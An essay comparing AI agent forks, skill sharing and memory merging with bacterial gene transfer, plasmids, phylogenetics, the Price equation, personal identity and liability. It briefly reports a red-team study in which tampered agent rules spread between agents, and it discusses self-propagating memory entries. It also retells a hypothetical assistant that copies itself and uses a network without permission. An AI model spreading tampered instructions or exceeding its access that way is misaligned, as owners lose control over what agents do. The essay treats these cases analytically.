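The closest parallel for agents is a patch to the harness code. A patch normally includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, and git applies the edit only where it finds those lines. If A has since rewritten that part of its harness, B's patch fails, much like a strand with too many mismatches. A patch that only creates a new file needs no matching lines, so it applies however far the forks have diverged. Distant forks should therefore exchange a higher proportion of additions to replacements, as *Aeromonas* does, although nobody seems to have measured this.

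Notes and skills written in ordinary language have no such barrier. A file of them copies perfectly however different the two agents are, and any mismatch between the agents becomes apparent only when the recipient tries to use the file.

One kind of distance between agents is a difference between their machines. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had one agent teach another to download research papers. The first instructions failed because the second agent's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. After several messages, the agents identified the differences, and another address for the same site worked.

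The agents may also run on different models. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, found that a skill file that greatly helped a strong model could do little for a weak one, or even make it perform worse than with no skill. They suspect that the strong model fills in steps the file leaves out. But *VeriSkill* (2026) reports that one skill, for writing programs that a computer can prove correct, helped every model tested in a new harness by 15.3 to 43.7 points. A skill that spells out its steps may transfer better between models. Forks usually share a model, so this matters mainly if the owner has moved one to a cheaper model.

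For A and B, the difference in their work probably matters more. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a skill for handling PDF files that improved through use in two professional roles, one that needed summaries for executives and one that needed data to load. Each version helped in its own role and hurt in the other. In *AutoRefine* (2026), by contrast, procedures learned in any of five fields, such as finance or healthcare, helped in the other four, though in four of the five fields, procedures from the same field helped most. Small differences between sources mean little because the runs weren't repeated. The system replaces field-specific details with general terms before it stores a procedure, which may explain why nothing got worse.

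In bacteria, then, distance makes a replacement less likely to happen. An agent's skill can always be copied, but it is less likely to work the further the two copies of the agent have diverged, so the owner has to test it on A's tasks afterwards.

### What an agent gains by copying a skill

*SkillFlow* (Tagkopoulos, Li and Tagkopoulos, April 2025) compares its way of sharing skills between agents to lateral gene transfer, another name for horizontal transfer. An agent that lacks a skill checks a register for another agent that has it, requests the code and adds it to its own. The register then lists the recipient as another source, much as a cell that receives a plasmid becomes a donor.

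Their cost model compares this with asking the other agent to do the job every time. Let C be the cost of contacting the other agent, E the cost of running the skill and B the price of buying it. An agent that needs the skill n times pays nC if it always asks. If it buys the skill, it pays C + B once and E for each use. Buying is therefore cheaper when

nC > C + B + nE

or, provided that C is greater than E, when

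n > (C + B) / (C − E)

Buying the skill never saves money if running it costs as much as asking for the result. With C = 4, E = 2 and B = 14, the agent saves money from the tenth use on.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues simulated this case with 20 skills whose costs varied at random around set averages. Buying a skill cost the recipient 40% more per task after 100 tasks than having the provider run it on request, but 17% less after 400. For both agents together, buying cost 37% less after 100 tasks because the provider no longer had to run the skill. This total counts the purchase price as a loss even though the provider receives it, so the real saving would be larger.

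They also tried the system on a calendar assistant that could get seven skills, such as checking traffic or finding coffee shops, from two other agents. The abstract reports a 24.8% improvement in time and cost "within a few iterations". This apparently refers to the fourth iteration, when the difference first became statistically significant. By the end, the assistant's average time per task was 46.4% lower than when it had to ask every time.

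These gains are in speed, not ability, because the assistant without sharing could get the same information by asking. All the agents ran on the same small model, and the researchers assumed that every transfer succeeded. Their results therefore show when sharing is worthwhile if distance and faulty code do no harm.

SkillFlow is closer to bacterial transformation than to conjugation. In SkillFlow, the recipient starts the transfer because it needs the skill for its task. Similarly, in transformation, the recipient uses its own proteins to take up DNA, although in SkillFlow the source is still running. In conjugation, the donor's machinery transfers the DNA, and the plasmid carries the genes for that machinery.

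In a later rewrite of the paper, Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos had agents search a public library of about 35,000 skills that developers had shared online. Success rose from 9.2% to 16.4% on tasks for which experts had added suitable skills. On another set of tasks, for which experts had added none, the agents used skills they found about 70% of the time but did no better.

### Content that promotes its own copying

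A skill for writing release notes spreads only if an agent or its owner has a reason to copy it, whereas the F plasmid carries genes for its own transfer. *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* distinguishes two ways in which a plasmid multiplies. It passes to both daughter cells when its host divides, and it passes to new hosts by conjugation. Spread by division depends directly on how well the host does, but spread by conjugation depends on it much less, so a plasmid can spread even if it harms its host.

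A simple model shows when this happens. Let p be the share of cells with the plasmid and c the amount by which it slows their multiplication. Let β be the rate at which a carrier would pass it on if every other cell lacked it. If no cell loses the plasmid, the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = (β − c) p(1 − p)

The plasmid spreads whenever β is greater than c. If it helps its host, c is negative and it can spread without any transfer.

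Plasmids generally reduce their hosts' fitness, according to *Variability of plasmid fitness effects contributes to plasmid persistence in bacterial communities*. Biologists call their survival despite this the plasmid paradox, and frequent transfer is one proposed explanation. Androsiuk and Tal (2026), in *Rethinking the plasmid paradox*, argue that some of the measured burdens may not matter in nature. In their model, a cell divides when the slowest of several processes finishes. Suppose building the membrane takes 40 minutes and making the cell's contents takes 30. A plasmid that lengthens the second process to 35 minutes doesn't delay division. A useless note in an agent's memory may likewise do no harm until it pushes a useful note out of the prompt.

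For agents, c would be how much an entry lowers the chance that the owner forks the agent, and β how often the entry reaches other agents because of its content. The clearest example of an entry that spreads because of its content is an instruction to pass itself on. Such an instruction need not be harmful. "Tell the other forks that the test server has moved" is useful as long as it is true, but agents can keep copying it after it is outdated. Nobody has a reason to copy a release-notes skill that no longer works, but an outdated instruction to spread the news can still prompt each new reader to pass it on.

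There is some evidence of spread between agents. During a two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues, someone tampered with the rules that one agent followed. When other agents asked about the rules, the agent shared them, although nobody had told it to. In a separate test, an agent refused to broadcast material meant to spread from agent to agent. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often either outcome occurs. The first case only partly resembles a plasmid, because the rules contained no instruction to share them and spread through the agent's readiness to answer questions.

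Some plasmids similarly move between cells without a full set of transfer genes. Olsen and colleagues describe one from a mouth bacterium that moved between strains of *E. coli* with the help of another plasmid. A union merge helps every entry spread in this way, so a false note can spread widely even if it contains nothing about copying.

### Exclusion and checks on incoming entries

Plasmid exclusion blocks only plasmids that are the same as, or closely related to, one the cell already has, so it does not protect the cell from harmful plasmids of other kinds. The plasmid carries the exclusion genes and benefits from them. *Protein Dynamics in F-like Bacterial Conjugation* notes that F plasmids with defects in both exclusion genes are unstable.

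A check for duplicates, such as the one MELD makes before it admits a claim, does a similar job for an agent. Like exclusion, it can start too late. If A updates its list of skills only at the end of a session, it may install the same skill from two forks on the same day. An even closer parallel would be a release-notes skill that included the line "do not install other skills for release notes". That line would protect the skill's place in A's memory by keeping out other release-notes skills, including better ones.

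Other checks test an entry's value. In *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026), an evaluator admits a procedure to a shared library only if evidence from several software projects supports it. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* accepts an edit to a skill only if the edit passes a validation step. Exclusion includes no such test. But a test of value can miss content that promotes its own copying, because a skill may do well on every test task and also contain an instruction to pass it on. To catch that instruction, someone has to check what else the skill makes the agent do.

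Bacteria do have more general defenses. Many make enzymes that cut up DNA lacking the cell's own chemical marks. An agent that accepts only files with a trusted signature has a similar defense. It also has a similar weakness, because a trusted fork can pass on a mistake.

### Copying one entry and reconciling two memories

Conjugation is a good model for copying a skill or a patch from B to A, since only A changes and no third agent appears. It fits the group evolution of coding agents less closely, because there a model reads another agent's record and writes new code instead of copying the old code.

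Conjugation is a poor model for reconciling two whole memories because it involves no comparison of the two sides, even when it is repeated in both directions.

For additions, two one-way copies are enough to give both forks both skills. But if A and B each overwrite their own database note with the other's at the same moment, A ends up with SQLite and B with Postgres, so they still disagree. If A copies from B first and B then copies from A, both end up with SQLite, but they agree only because A went first, and neither has checked the database.

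## What merging does to lines of descent

If fork A copies one skill from fork B, the agents' family tree doesn't change, because A still descends from the base alone. But if the owner merges both forks into a new agent, M, then M descends from both. In a tree, exactly one path connects any two members, but M has two paths back to the base, one through each fork. The diagram now contains a loop, so it is a network.

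### One merge, several family trees

M's individual entries are easier to trace than M as a whole. The table assumes that the owner has confirmed the move to Postgres and combined the two harness edits.

| Entry in M | Origin | Closest relative of M's version |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: checking code for security holes | A wrote it | A's |
| Skill: writing release notes | B wrote it | B's |
| Database note: Postgres | A's edit of the base's note | A's |
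| Old note that neither fork changed | The base | A's and B's equally |
| Harness line: load the 50 newest notes about the current project | A's edit and B's edit combined | Depends on the part |

A family tree for the release-notes skill puts M next to B, while a tree for the security skill puts M next to A. Both trees are correct, because each describes the history of one skill.

Each part of the harness line has one parent, although the line as a whole seems to have two. The number 50 came from A and the restriction to the current project came from B. Geneticists handle recombination inside a gene the same way, by treating the pieces on either side of the break separately. This always works for DNA because a cell copies each letter from a single template, but it can fail for notes. If a language model condenses ten notes from both forks into one sentence, every part of that sentence may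 come from several notes.

### Bacteria with thousands of family trees

Every bacterium forms when one cell divides, so all bacteria belong to a single tree of cell divisions, however many genes they have exchanged. Biologists often try to recover that tree by comparing whole genomes. Thomas Sakoparnig, Chris Field and Erik van Nimwegen (2021) argue in *Whole genome phylogenies reflect the distributions of recombination rates* that this method fails for many species.

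One study compared 91 wild strains of *E. coli* from a riverbank in Minnesota and one laboratory strain, using the 2.76 million letters of DNA that all 92 share. It cut this DNA into blocks of 3,000 letters and built a family tree from each. Nearly every block was statistically incompatible with the tree for the whole genome and with the trees from all the other blocks. Half the branches in the whole-genome tree appeared in fewer than a quarter of the block trees. The study estimated that the family tree changes many thousands of times along the genome.

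Yet the trees they built from random halves of the blocks were very similar, and two thirds of the whole-genome tree's branches appeared every time. Sakoparnig and colleagues compared strains in pairs to test whether this kind of agreement means, as many biologists had thought, that the exchanges cancel out and leave the tree of cell divisions. Two close relatives share long stretches of almost identical DNA, inherited from their last common ancestor. Other stretches differ much more because one strain has replaced its version with imported DNA. More distantly related pairs have less of the inherited DNA left, and most pairs have none, so averaging over their genomes can't recover the cell divisions.

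Human genomes suggest a better explanation for the agreement. Humans reproduce sexually, so they have no tree of simple divisions. But trees built from many human DNA segments also converge on one result, and it reflects which populations have interbred. The whole-genome tree of *E. coli* likewise probably reflects which lineages have exchanged DNA most. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is an exception, because its strains are closely related and have inherited most or all of their DNA by division.

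A little exchange is enough to erase the record of descent, because one import can replace thousands of DNA letters while a mutation changes one. In simulations with imports of 12,000 letters, the ancestry of most DNA still matched the cell divisions when there was one import per thousand mutations. At 300 imports per thousand mutations, imports had overwritten almost every position on every branch of the family tree.

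The same mistake is possible with agents. If an owner grouped 100 agents by how many notes they share, the groups might show which agents use the same skill library rather than which ones came from the same fork. The owner needs a log of the forks to trace descent.

### Does a single tree of life survive?

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued in *Phylogenetic Classification and the Universal Tree* (1999) that if genes have moved between lineages often enough, no single tree can represent the history of life, and better methods won't find one. His critics replied that some genes rarely move and can serve as the basis for a tree. In 2006 Francesca Ciccarelli and colleagues built a tree of 191 species from 31 such genes. Tal Dagan and William Martin objected that this was a "tree of one percent", since 31 genes are only about 1% of a typical bacterial genome.

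Biologists have had a similar argument about *E. coli* alone. *Organised Genome Dynamics in the Escherichia coli Species* (Touchon, Hoede and colleagues, 2009) compared 20 strains and concluded that recombination, although much more frequent than mutation, does not hide the family tree. The paper based the tree on the 1,976 genes that all the strains have. The strains average 4,721 genes each, so the tree left out more than half of a typical strain's genes.

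Leopold, Sawyer and colleagues (2011) came to the opposite conclusion in *Obscured phylogeny and possible recombinational dormancy in Escherichia coli*. They took four segments of about 25,000 letters from different quarters of the chromosome and applied four tree-building methods to each. No method gave the same tree for different segments. They warned that adding more DNA could make the history less clear.

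The 2021 results suggest how both could be partly right. Touchon and colleagues found that enough *E. coli* DNA does produce a stable tree, but that tree may reflect which bacteria exchanged genes with each other. Bacteria still have a tree of cell divisions, whether or not anybody can reconstruct it. Doolittle's challenge is stronger when applied to what the tree of cell divisions explains, because it may reveal little about where a given bacterium got its genes.

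Merging breaks the tree of descent because the merged agent, M, is a new agent that comes from two others. Bacterial conjugation can't break the tree this way, because it makes no new cell. Animals also have loops in their cell ancestry, because a fertilized egg comes from two cells. With agents, unlike bacteria or animals, software can log every fork and merge as it happens, so that the full network is known. A tree with a few extra lines is a good summary of that network as long as merges are rare.

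### What makes an agent a parent

Developers who keep a log of an agent's descent must decide which agents to record as parents. A bacterium's parent is the cell that divided to produce it, whatever genes it later acquires. Developers have no agreed definition for merged agents. A parent could be any agent that made a difference to the new one, any agent that supplied a large enough share of its state, or the agent it most resembles. All three criteria identify the same parent for a simple fork, but not in some other cases.

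Suppose the base has 160 entries and each fork adds 40. M keeps all 160, plus 38 of A's additions and two of B's, so A supplied 95% of the new entries. Both forks are parents by the causal criterion, because both made a difference to M. Only A is a parent by resemblance, because M shares 198 of its 200 entries with A and 162 with B. The answer by share depends on the threshold. The share also has to exclude the base, because otherwise B's share would be 81% of M, even though A also has all but two of those entries.

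Counting entries can also badly understate B's contribution. If one of B's two entries is as valuable as the block trick in the experiment by Cloos and colleagues, B's 5% may matter more than A's 95%.

Suppose A reads B's logs and writes its own skill for release notes, without copying any text. B is not a parent by share, because it supplied none of A's state, and A still resembles its earlier self far more than it resembles B. But B made a difference if A would not have written the skill without those logs. Researchers who study culture sometimes use a broader kind of ancestry that counts such influence. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) treats song styles this way, linking one individual to another wherever the first influenced the second's singing. This kind of ancestry is hard to limit, because the user who talked to A and the manual that A consulted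 also influenced A.

A merge can return the base unchanged, and the merge method determines whether the forks affected the result. If the owner reviews every change and rejects them all, M would have been the same without either fork, so neither made a difference. An intersection merge, which keeps only what both forks have, can produce the same 160 entries. But if the owner had left B out, A's security skill would have survived, so B affected M by lacking that skill, and A affected M in the same way. Both are therefore parents by the causal criterion, although neither supplied anything new.

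| Case | Made a difference | Supplied state, leaving out the base | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| M takes 95% of its new entries from A | A and B | Mostly A | A |
| A reads B's logs and writes a skill | A's earlier state and B | A's earlier state | A's earlier state |
| The owner rejects every change | Neither fork | Neither fork | The base |
| An intersection merge leaves only the base | A and B | Neither fork | The base |

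Git avoids the problem by listing parents according to the type of merge. An ordinary merge lists both branches as parents, even when a setting discards everything from one of them. A "squash" merge lists only one parent, even if it takes every edit from the other branch. An owner therefore can't rely on git's history to tell which branches contributed to the result.

Resemblance is the weakest criterion. It fails for agents for the same reason it fails for *E. coli*, and it would also count two forks as relatives if each had written the same skill independently. The other two criteria serve different purposes. If M has a false belief, the owner needs to find every agent that influenced M, including those whose logs M only read. To find out which fork's files M contains, the owner needs to know what M copied. It would be clearest to call an agent a parent only if M copied something from it,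 to list the agents whose logs M read separately, and to record both for each entry.

### How many ancestors an evolved agent has

The choice of criterion changes a published result. Weng and colleagues counted 17 ancestors for the best agent from group evolution and nine for the best agent from isolated branches. They used the causal criterion, which includes every earlier agent that contributed to the final one.

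Each agent in either system has only one parent if we count only the inheritance of code. Weng and colleagues write that their best agent took eight iterations to reach its final score. If this means eight successive patches, eight of its ancestors, including the starting agent, are ancestors by code, and the other nine supplied only information. All nine ancestors of the isolated agent are ancestors by code. The two agents' lines of code descent are therefore about the same length.

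The difference also nearly disappears for larger groups. The five best agents from isolated branches had 16 ancestors between them, and the five best from group evolution had 18. So the isolated system drew on almost as many earlier agents, but their discoveries stayed in separate lines. This supports Weng and colleagues' main claim, that sharing brings scattered discoveries together in one agent, better than the comparison of 17 with nine does. However, a model that reads a pool of records may use only some of them, so counting them all would give too high a number.

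### Offspring with several parents in the Price equation

Biologists also need to know who descends from whom to measure selection. One standard tool is an equation that George Price published in 1970. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) explains that it divides the change in a population's average trait into selection and everything else, and that it applies to far more than organisms. One of Price's examples is a shopper who picks the best apples from a grocer's stock, where each apple in the basket counts as its own descendant.

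Let z be the value of some trait in an ancestor, w its number of offspring, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average and its own value. With a bar for a population average, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term, selection, is a covariance that is positive if ancestors with a high z tend to have more offspring. The second is the average difference between offspring and parent, where a parent with more offspring counts for more.

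The equation assumes that every offspring has exactly one parent, as *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2025) points out. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, removed that restriction. Their version starts with links, one for each connection between an ancestor and a descendant. Let a be an ancestor's number of links to descendants, d a descendant's number of links to ancestors, and z′ the descendant's trait. In this notation,

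Δz̄ = Cov(a/ā, z) + L − Cov(d/d̄, z′)

where L is the average of z′ − z over all the links. That average counts a descendant with two parents twice, and the last term corrects for this. If every descendant has one parent, the last term is zero and Price's equation is left. The new version also covers descendants with no ancestors in the population, such as an agent that the owner installs from scratch.

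In a small example, a third fork, C, still has the old SQLite note. A Postgres note scores 1 and an SQLite note scores 0. The owner merges A and B into M, which keeps the Postgres note, then retires A and B and leaves C running. The share of agents with the Postgres note rises from one in three to one in two, so Δz̄ is 1/6.

Each of the three ancestors has one link, so they don't differ in a and the first term is zero. The note changes along only one of the three links, from B to M, and it changes by 1, so L is 1/3. M has two links to ancestors and C has one. Dividing these counts by their average of 1.5 gives 4/3 and 2/3, and their covariance with the new notes is 1/6. The total is 0 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, as it should be.

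When agents only fork, the average number of offspring shows how fast the population grows. This no longer holds after a merge. A, B and C have one offspring each, yet the population has shrunk from three to two, because M counts as a full offspring of both A and B.

To fix this, one could divide the credit for M between its parents, as biologists often do for animals by counting half an offspring for each. But there are several ways to divide it:

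| Credit for M | Offspring of A, B and C | Selection | Difference between offspring and parents | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to both | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.333 | −0.167 |
| Half each | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.083 | +0.250 | 0 |
| 95% to A, 5% to B | 0.95, 0.05, 1 | +0.142 | +0.025 | 0 |
| All to A | 1, 0, 1 | +0.167 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1/6, apart from rounding. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) describes the equation as a statement about the difference between two assemblages, and that difference is the same however one assigns the credit. But the part that counts as selection ranges from negative to positive, so whether selection on agents favored the Postgres note depends on how one defines a parent.

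Tracing the notes instead of the agents avoids the problem. A's Postgres note has one copy in the new population, B's SQLite note has none, and C's note has one. The original Price equation is enough for this case, shown in the last row of the table, but not for cases where a model writes one new note from several old ones.

### Whether a fork survives the merge

An owner might also ask whether A still exists after the merge. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed human versions of this question in *Personal Identity* (1971). In one case, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people wake up with his character and memories. He can't be both of them, because they would then be the same person as each other, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet it seems odd to call this death when either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded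 that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity, and that this continuity can hold between one person and two later ones.

Parfit then considered fusion, in which two people become one person who remembers both lives. If one intends to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person can intend to visit both. Other traits conflict, and he suggested that if one person hated red hair and the other loved it, the new person would be indifferent. M can keep both copies' skills, just as the new person can keep both travel plans. But conflicting beliefs about facts can't be averaged like tastes. No database is halfway between SQLite and Postgres, though M could be unsure which one the project uses.

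Parfit also imagined beings that unite every autumn and divide every spring. Their lives form a network like the one formed by agents that regularly merge and fork. After enough years, each being is continuous with so many earlier ones that it learns very little from being continuous with any one of them. If every merge joins two agents with no ancestors in common, an agent has two parents, four grandparents and, after ten rounds, 1,024 ancestors in the earliest generation. In a population of 1,000 agents, the lines must overlap by then.

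Parfit therefore thought that such beings would care more about connectedness. Two selves are connected if they have direct psychological links, for example if the later self remembers the earlier one's experience or carries out its intention. Connectedness comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links, so it can persist even when the two selves have no direct links left. He wanted to think about human lives in terms of connectedness too, and to stop asking whether somebody is still the same person when we would learn nothing from the answer.

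In the lopsided merge, M keeps 99% of A's entries and 81% of B's, but only 5% of what B added after the fork. These figures are more useful to the owner than a ruling on whether B survived. A better measure would give more weight to important entries, such as the persona file. Connectedness can also fade quickly, even when the chain from A is unbroken. If an agent's memory has limited room and each merge keeps half of what it had before, about 3% of A's entries remain after five merges.

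### Is a perfect merge impossible?

ClawSouls' summary of Lee's *Agent Identity Fork* (March 2026) takes the stricter view that a perfect merge of substantially diverged copies is "theoretically impossible" and that the result is always a new identity. The reasons it gives are that union and intersection merges both have drawbacks, and that a selective merge depends on somebody's choice of what to keep. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AIs might think of themselves, likewise describes copying as perfect but merging as imperfect.

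Whether Lee is right depends on what "perfect" means. If M has to be identical to both forks, the claim is true because, as Parfit argued about the divided man, nothing can be identical to both A and B when they differ from each other. But the same is true of two drafts of a letter, and it gives an owner no reason to avoid merging.

The claim is false if a perfect merge is one that loses no information. M can keep every entry from both forks and label each with the fork it came from, so anyone could rebuild A and B exactly from M's files.

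A perfect merge could also mean that M keeps everything from A and B without contradicting itself. This is possible if A has learned only about security and B only about writing, however much each has learned. It is not possible if the forks hold incompatible beliefs about the same thing, even if that is their only difference. Dates and contexts can resolve some of these conflicts, as they might for the two database notes.

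The most demanding standard for a merge would require the merged agent, M, to respond to every request exactly as both forks, A and B, would. M could come close by loading A's notes for security work and B's for writing. But it can't meet the standard when the forks would respond differently to the same request. If someone asks which database the project uses, and A would say Postgres while B would say SQLite, M can't give both as its one answer. An owner usually wouldn't want M to meet this standard anyway, because M would also keep both forks' mistakes.

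Lee's conclusion that an intersection merge effectively kills both forks is also too strong if survival is a matter of degree. In the example, the merge would keep 160 of each fork's 200 entries. The forks would lose everything they had learned since the split, which is a serious loss but not the same as deletion.

### Who answers for a merged agent

Courts can't leave responsibility as vague as Parfit was willing to leave identity. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow home internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one did it.

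Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out a unit with stable goals so that penalties can change its behavior. They illustrate thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty misbehaves and doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna is useless. But if each twin is content as long as either gets her way, the law has to penalize both as if they were one. By the same reasoning, two forks may be one agent for legal purposes if they have the same goals, but not if they have rival goals.

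Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and the cryptographic keys that prove an action is its own. An AI with the main key could give other AIs limited permissions, for example to inspect network settings or to spend up to $100. Each action would be signed, so investigators could trace it through the chain of permissions to the company and its owners. Responsibility would depend on which keys signed the action, so a court wouldn't need to decide whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's.

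An A-corp could not escape liability by blaming one of its agents for exceeding its authority. It would pay damages from its own property. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but could be personally liable for fraud, for leaving the company with too little money, or for ordering the wrongdoing.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to solve the thick problem as well. An AI with the main key could lose everything by sharing it with an agent with other goals, so it would share full control only with agents that want the same things. Companies that chose badly would run out of money. This part is more speculative because it depends on AIs protecting their company's assets and judging each other's goals well.

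The rule is simple to apply in the running example if A, B and M all act for the same company, A-corp. A-corp was responsible for B's actions before the merge, and it remains responsible for them afterwards, even if the owner has deleted B.

Liability is harder to assign when the merged agents act for separate A-corps. Suppose B causes damage, and its A-corp owes more than it can pay. If the owner merges B into M, which acts for A's company, B's company keeps the debt while A's company earns money from B's skills. When two ordinary corporations formally merge, the surviving one takes on the debts of both, and courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to evade creditors. But copying B's memory takes nothing away from B's company, which still has the files, so a court might not see a transfer at all. A rule that debts follow the agent's state would close this gap, but it would have to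 specify how much of that state M must take. If any copied entry were enough, A's company could become liable for all of B's debts by copying one skill for writing release notes.

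## Does merging make a population sexual?

Agents that multiply only by forking form an asexual population, in which every agent has one parent and inherits that parent's whole state. Merging gives some agents two parents, as most animals have. But biologists define sex by what happens to the inherited variants, not by the number of parents. By some definitions, bacteria have no sex even though they acquire genes from other cells.

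### Sex as fusion and halving

Most human cells have 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, with one chromosome of each pair from the mother and one from the father. Eggs and sperm come from meiosis, a kind of cell division that leaves each with only one chromosome from each pair. When an egg and a sperm fuse, the child has 46 again. *Birds Do It, Bees Do It, but Candida albicans Does It Differently* (Robinson, 2008) explains that without meiosis the number of chromosomes would double every generation. A child would have 92 and a grandchild 184.

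The halving also means that if a woman inherited one variant of a gene from her mother and a different one from her father, each of her eggs gets only one of them, with equal chances. Because paired chromosomes exchange pieces, an egg can also carry some variants from her mother and others from her father.

Weedall and Hall (2015), in *Sexual reproduction and genetic exchange in parasitic protists*, define true sex as the fusion of two cells, the fusion of their nuclei, and meiosis. Only eukaryotes, whose cells have nuclei, do all three. The definition doesn't require offspring. Michod (2008) points out that in viruses, bacteria and most of the simpler eukaryotes, individuals multiply by processes such as division or budding and have sex only occasionally, usually under stress. A population of agents that usually forks and sometimes merges could therefore be sexual even if merging doesn't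 add any agents.

### Sex that adds no individuals

The ciliate *Tetrahymena* shows that sex can be completely separate from reproduction. Each cell has a large nucleus, which runs the cell, and a small one, which is almost inactive until the cell mates. *Tetrahymena meiosis* (Loidl, 2021) describes what happens when two starved cells of different mating types meet.

The cells pair up, and the small nucleus in each goes through meiosis, producing four nuclei, three of which break down. The remaining one divides into two identical nuclei. One stays, and the other crosses into the partner and fuses with the nucleus that stayed there. Both cells now have the same new set of genes, half from each. They destroy their old large nuclei and build new ones from the fused nucleus. The partners then separate. According to *Abandoning sex*, many wild *Tetrahymena* have lost the small nucleus and can't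 mate, but they still divide.

The two cells never fuse completely, so ciliates don't quite fit Weedall and Hall's definition. Biologists still count the process as sex because it includes meiosis and a fusion of nuclei. An owner could do something similar with forks A and B by making one selective merge, loading the result into both, and restarting them. There would still be two agents, with identical files, and they would diverge again as they worked.

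### Whether bacteria have sex

Bacteria have no meiosis, and their cells don't fuse to exchange genes. Olsen and colleagues still speak of bacterial sex, which they define as inheriting DNA from any source other than a cell's one parent. Applied to agents, that definition would count it as sex when A copies the release-notes skill from B, or when an agent downloads a skill from a public library. This is too broad to help much here, because it would make nearly every agent population sexual.

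Under a stricter definition, a process is sex only if natural selection favored it for the benefits of exchanging genes. Conjugation probably fails this test, because the genes specific to it are on the plasmid and spread the plasmid itself. Viruses that carry bacterial DNA from host to host do so by accident. The proteins that splice incoming DNA into the chromosome also repair DNA and restart stalled copying. *E. coli* that lack any one of three such proteins are only half as viable, even when they can't exchange genes.

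The uptake of loose DNA is harder to classify. It may be a way of feeding, since DNA supplies the building blocks for more DNA. *Haemophilus influenzae* switches on its uptake genes when those building blocks run short, but not in response to DNA damage. *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction* (2026) argues instead that DNA uptake has the essential features of sexual reproduction, because genomes from separate parents recombine into a new one. It also notes that *Bacillus subtilis* has to activate about 40 genes to take up DNA, though a cell might need that many genes to feed on DNA too. *Why do bacteria engage in homologous recombination?* (2009) explores whether selection maintains recombination in bacteria because the resulting variation helps them adapt, but describes the reasons as still elusive.

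If sex were defined by its purpose, merging would fit the definition better than conjugation does, because owners merge forks to combine what the forks have learned. But a merge meant to combine two lineages may keep only one of them.

### An argument from effects

Another approach is to ignore both mechanism and purpose and ask whether merging does to a population what sex does. It would have to meet four conditions:

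- Merging joins variants that arose in separate lineages.
- The copies of a merged agent inherit the new combination.
- Rival variants at one locus separate again later.
- All this happens often enough to affect the population.

In a population that meets all four conditions, whether a variant spreads or disappears can depend largely on its own effects, whereas in a purely asexual population it also depends on everything else in the variant's lineage. This argument applies population genetics to agents in a way that isn't standard in either field, so each condition needs checking.

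Merging can join variants from separate lineages, as when a merged agent has both the security skill and the release-notes skill, but only if the forks have first learned different things. Sex in malaria parasites has a similar limit. The parasites must go through a sexual stage to complete their life cycle, yet Weedall and Hall report that their populations range from sexual to nearly clonal. Unrelated parasites often mate in Africa, where transmission is intense, and do so less often in Southeast Asia, where it is less intense. A parasite that mates with a member of its own clone goes through every step of sex but produces no new combinations of genes. Similarly, an owner who forks an agent and merges the copies a few hours later will get almost no new combinations of skills.

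When somebody forks a merged agent, the fork inherits the whole combination, whereas an animal's next meiosis may break it up. A single merge can therefore have large effects if many people fork the merged agent. Weedall and Hall describe something like this in *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that mates only in cats. Three clonal lineages account for the parasites found in people, and two of them seem to be the first- and second-generation offspring of a cross that involved the third.

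### Union merges never separate anything

Many merges fail the condition that rival variants separate. After a union merge, the agent has both database notes, Postgres and SQLite. If it forks, each copy has both notes. If one of those copies then merges with another agent by union, it gains that agent's notes too. The alternatives accumulate, as chromosomes would in a sexual species without meiosis.

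Accumulation also favors any entry that is present over its absence, whatever the entry contains. Suppose a share p of the agents have an entry, and every new agent is the union of two parents chosen at random. The new agent lacks the entry only if both parents lack it, so the share in the next round is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

If the merge instead picks one parent's version at random, leaving the entry out if that parent lacks it, the share stays at p on average. If it keeps only entries that both parents have, the share falls to p².

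| Round | Union | One parent's version at random | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 34% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 57% | 10% | practically 0 |

After five rounds of union merging, about 97% of the agents would have the entry. It need not have helped any of them.

The entry can spread even if it does its carriers considerable harm. Suppose it lowers an agent's chance of being a parent by a fraction s. While the entry is rare, union merging doubles its frequency each round and selection multiplies it by 1 − s, so it spreads as long as 2(1 − s) is greater than 1. An entry that makes its carriers 40% less likely to become parents would still reach the whole population. Meiosis prevents this for ordinary genes, since each variant gets into only half of the eggs or sperm.

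Union merging does damage more slowly if most new agents are plain forks. If only a tenth come from union merges, an entry that starts in 10% of agents takes about 25 rounds to reach 57%, instead of three. Its growth then has the same mathematical form as the spread of a plasmid through bacteria.

Some DNA gets around the fairness of meiosis. Mobile genetic elements are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and a parent with extra copies passes them to more than half of its offspring. *The biological and evolutionary consequences of competition between DNA sequences* proposes that sex let these elements spread through early eukaryote populations, and that they may have been the first to benefit from it. In a population of agents that merge by union, every entry has this advantage without any special ability to copy itself.

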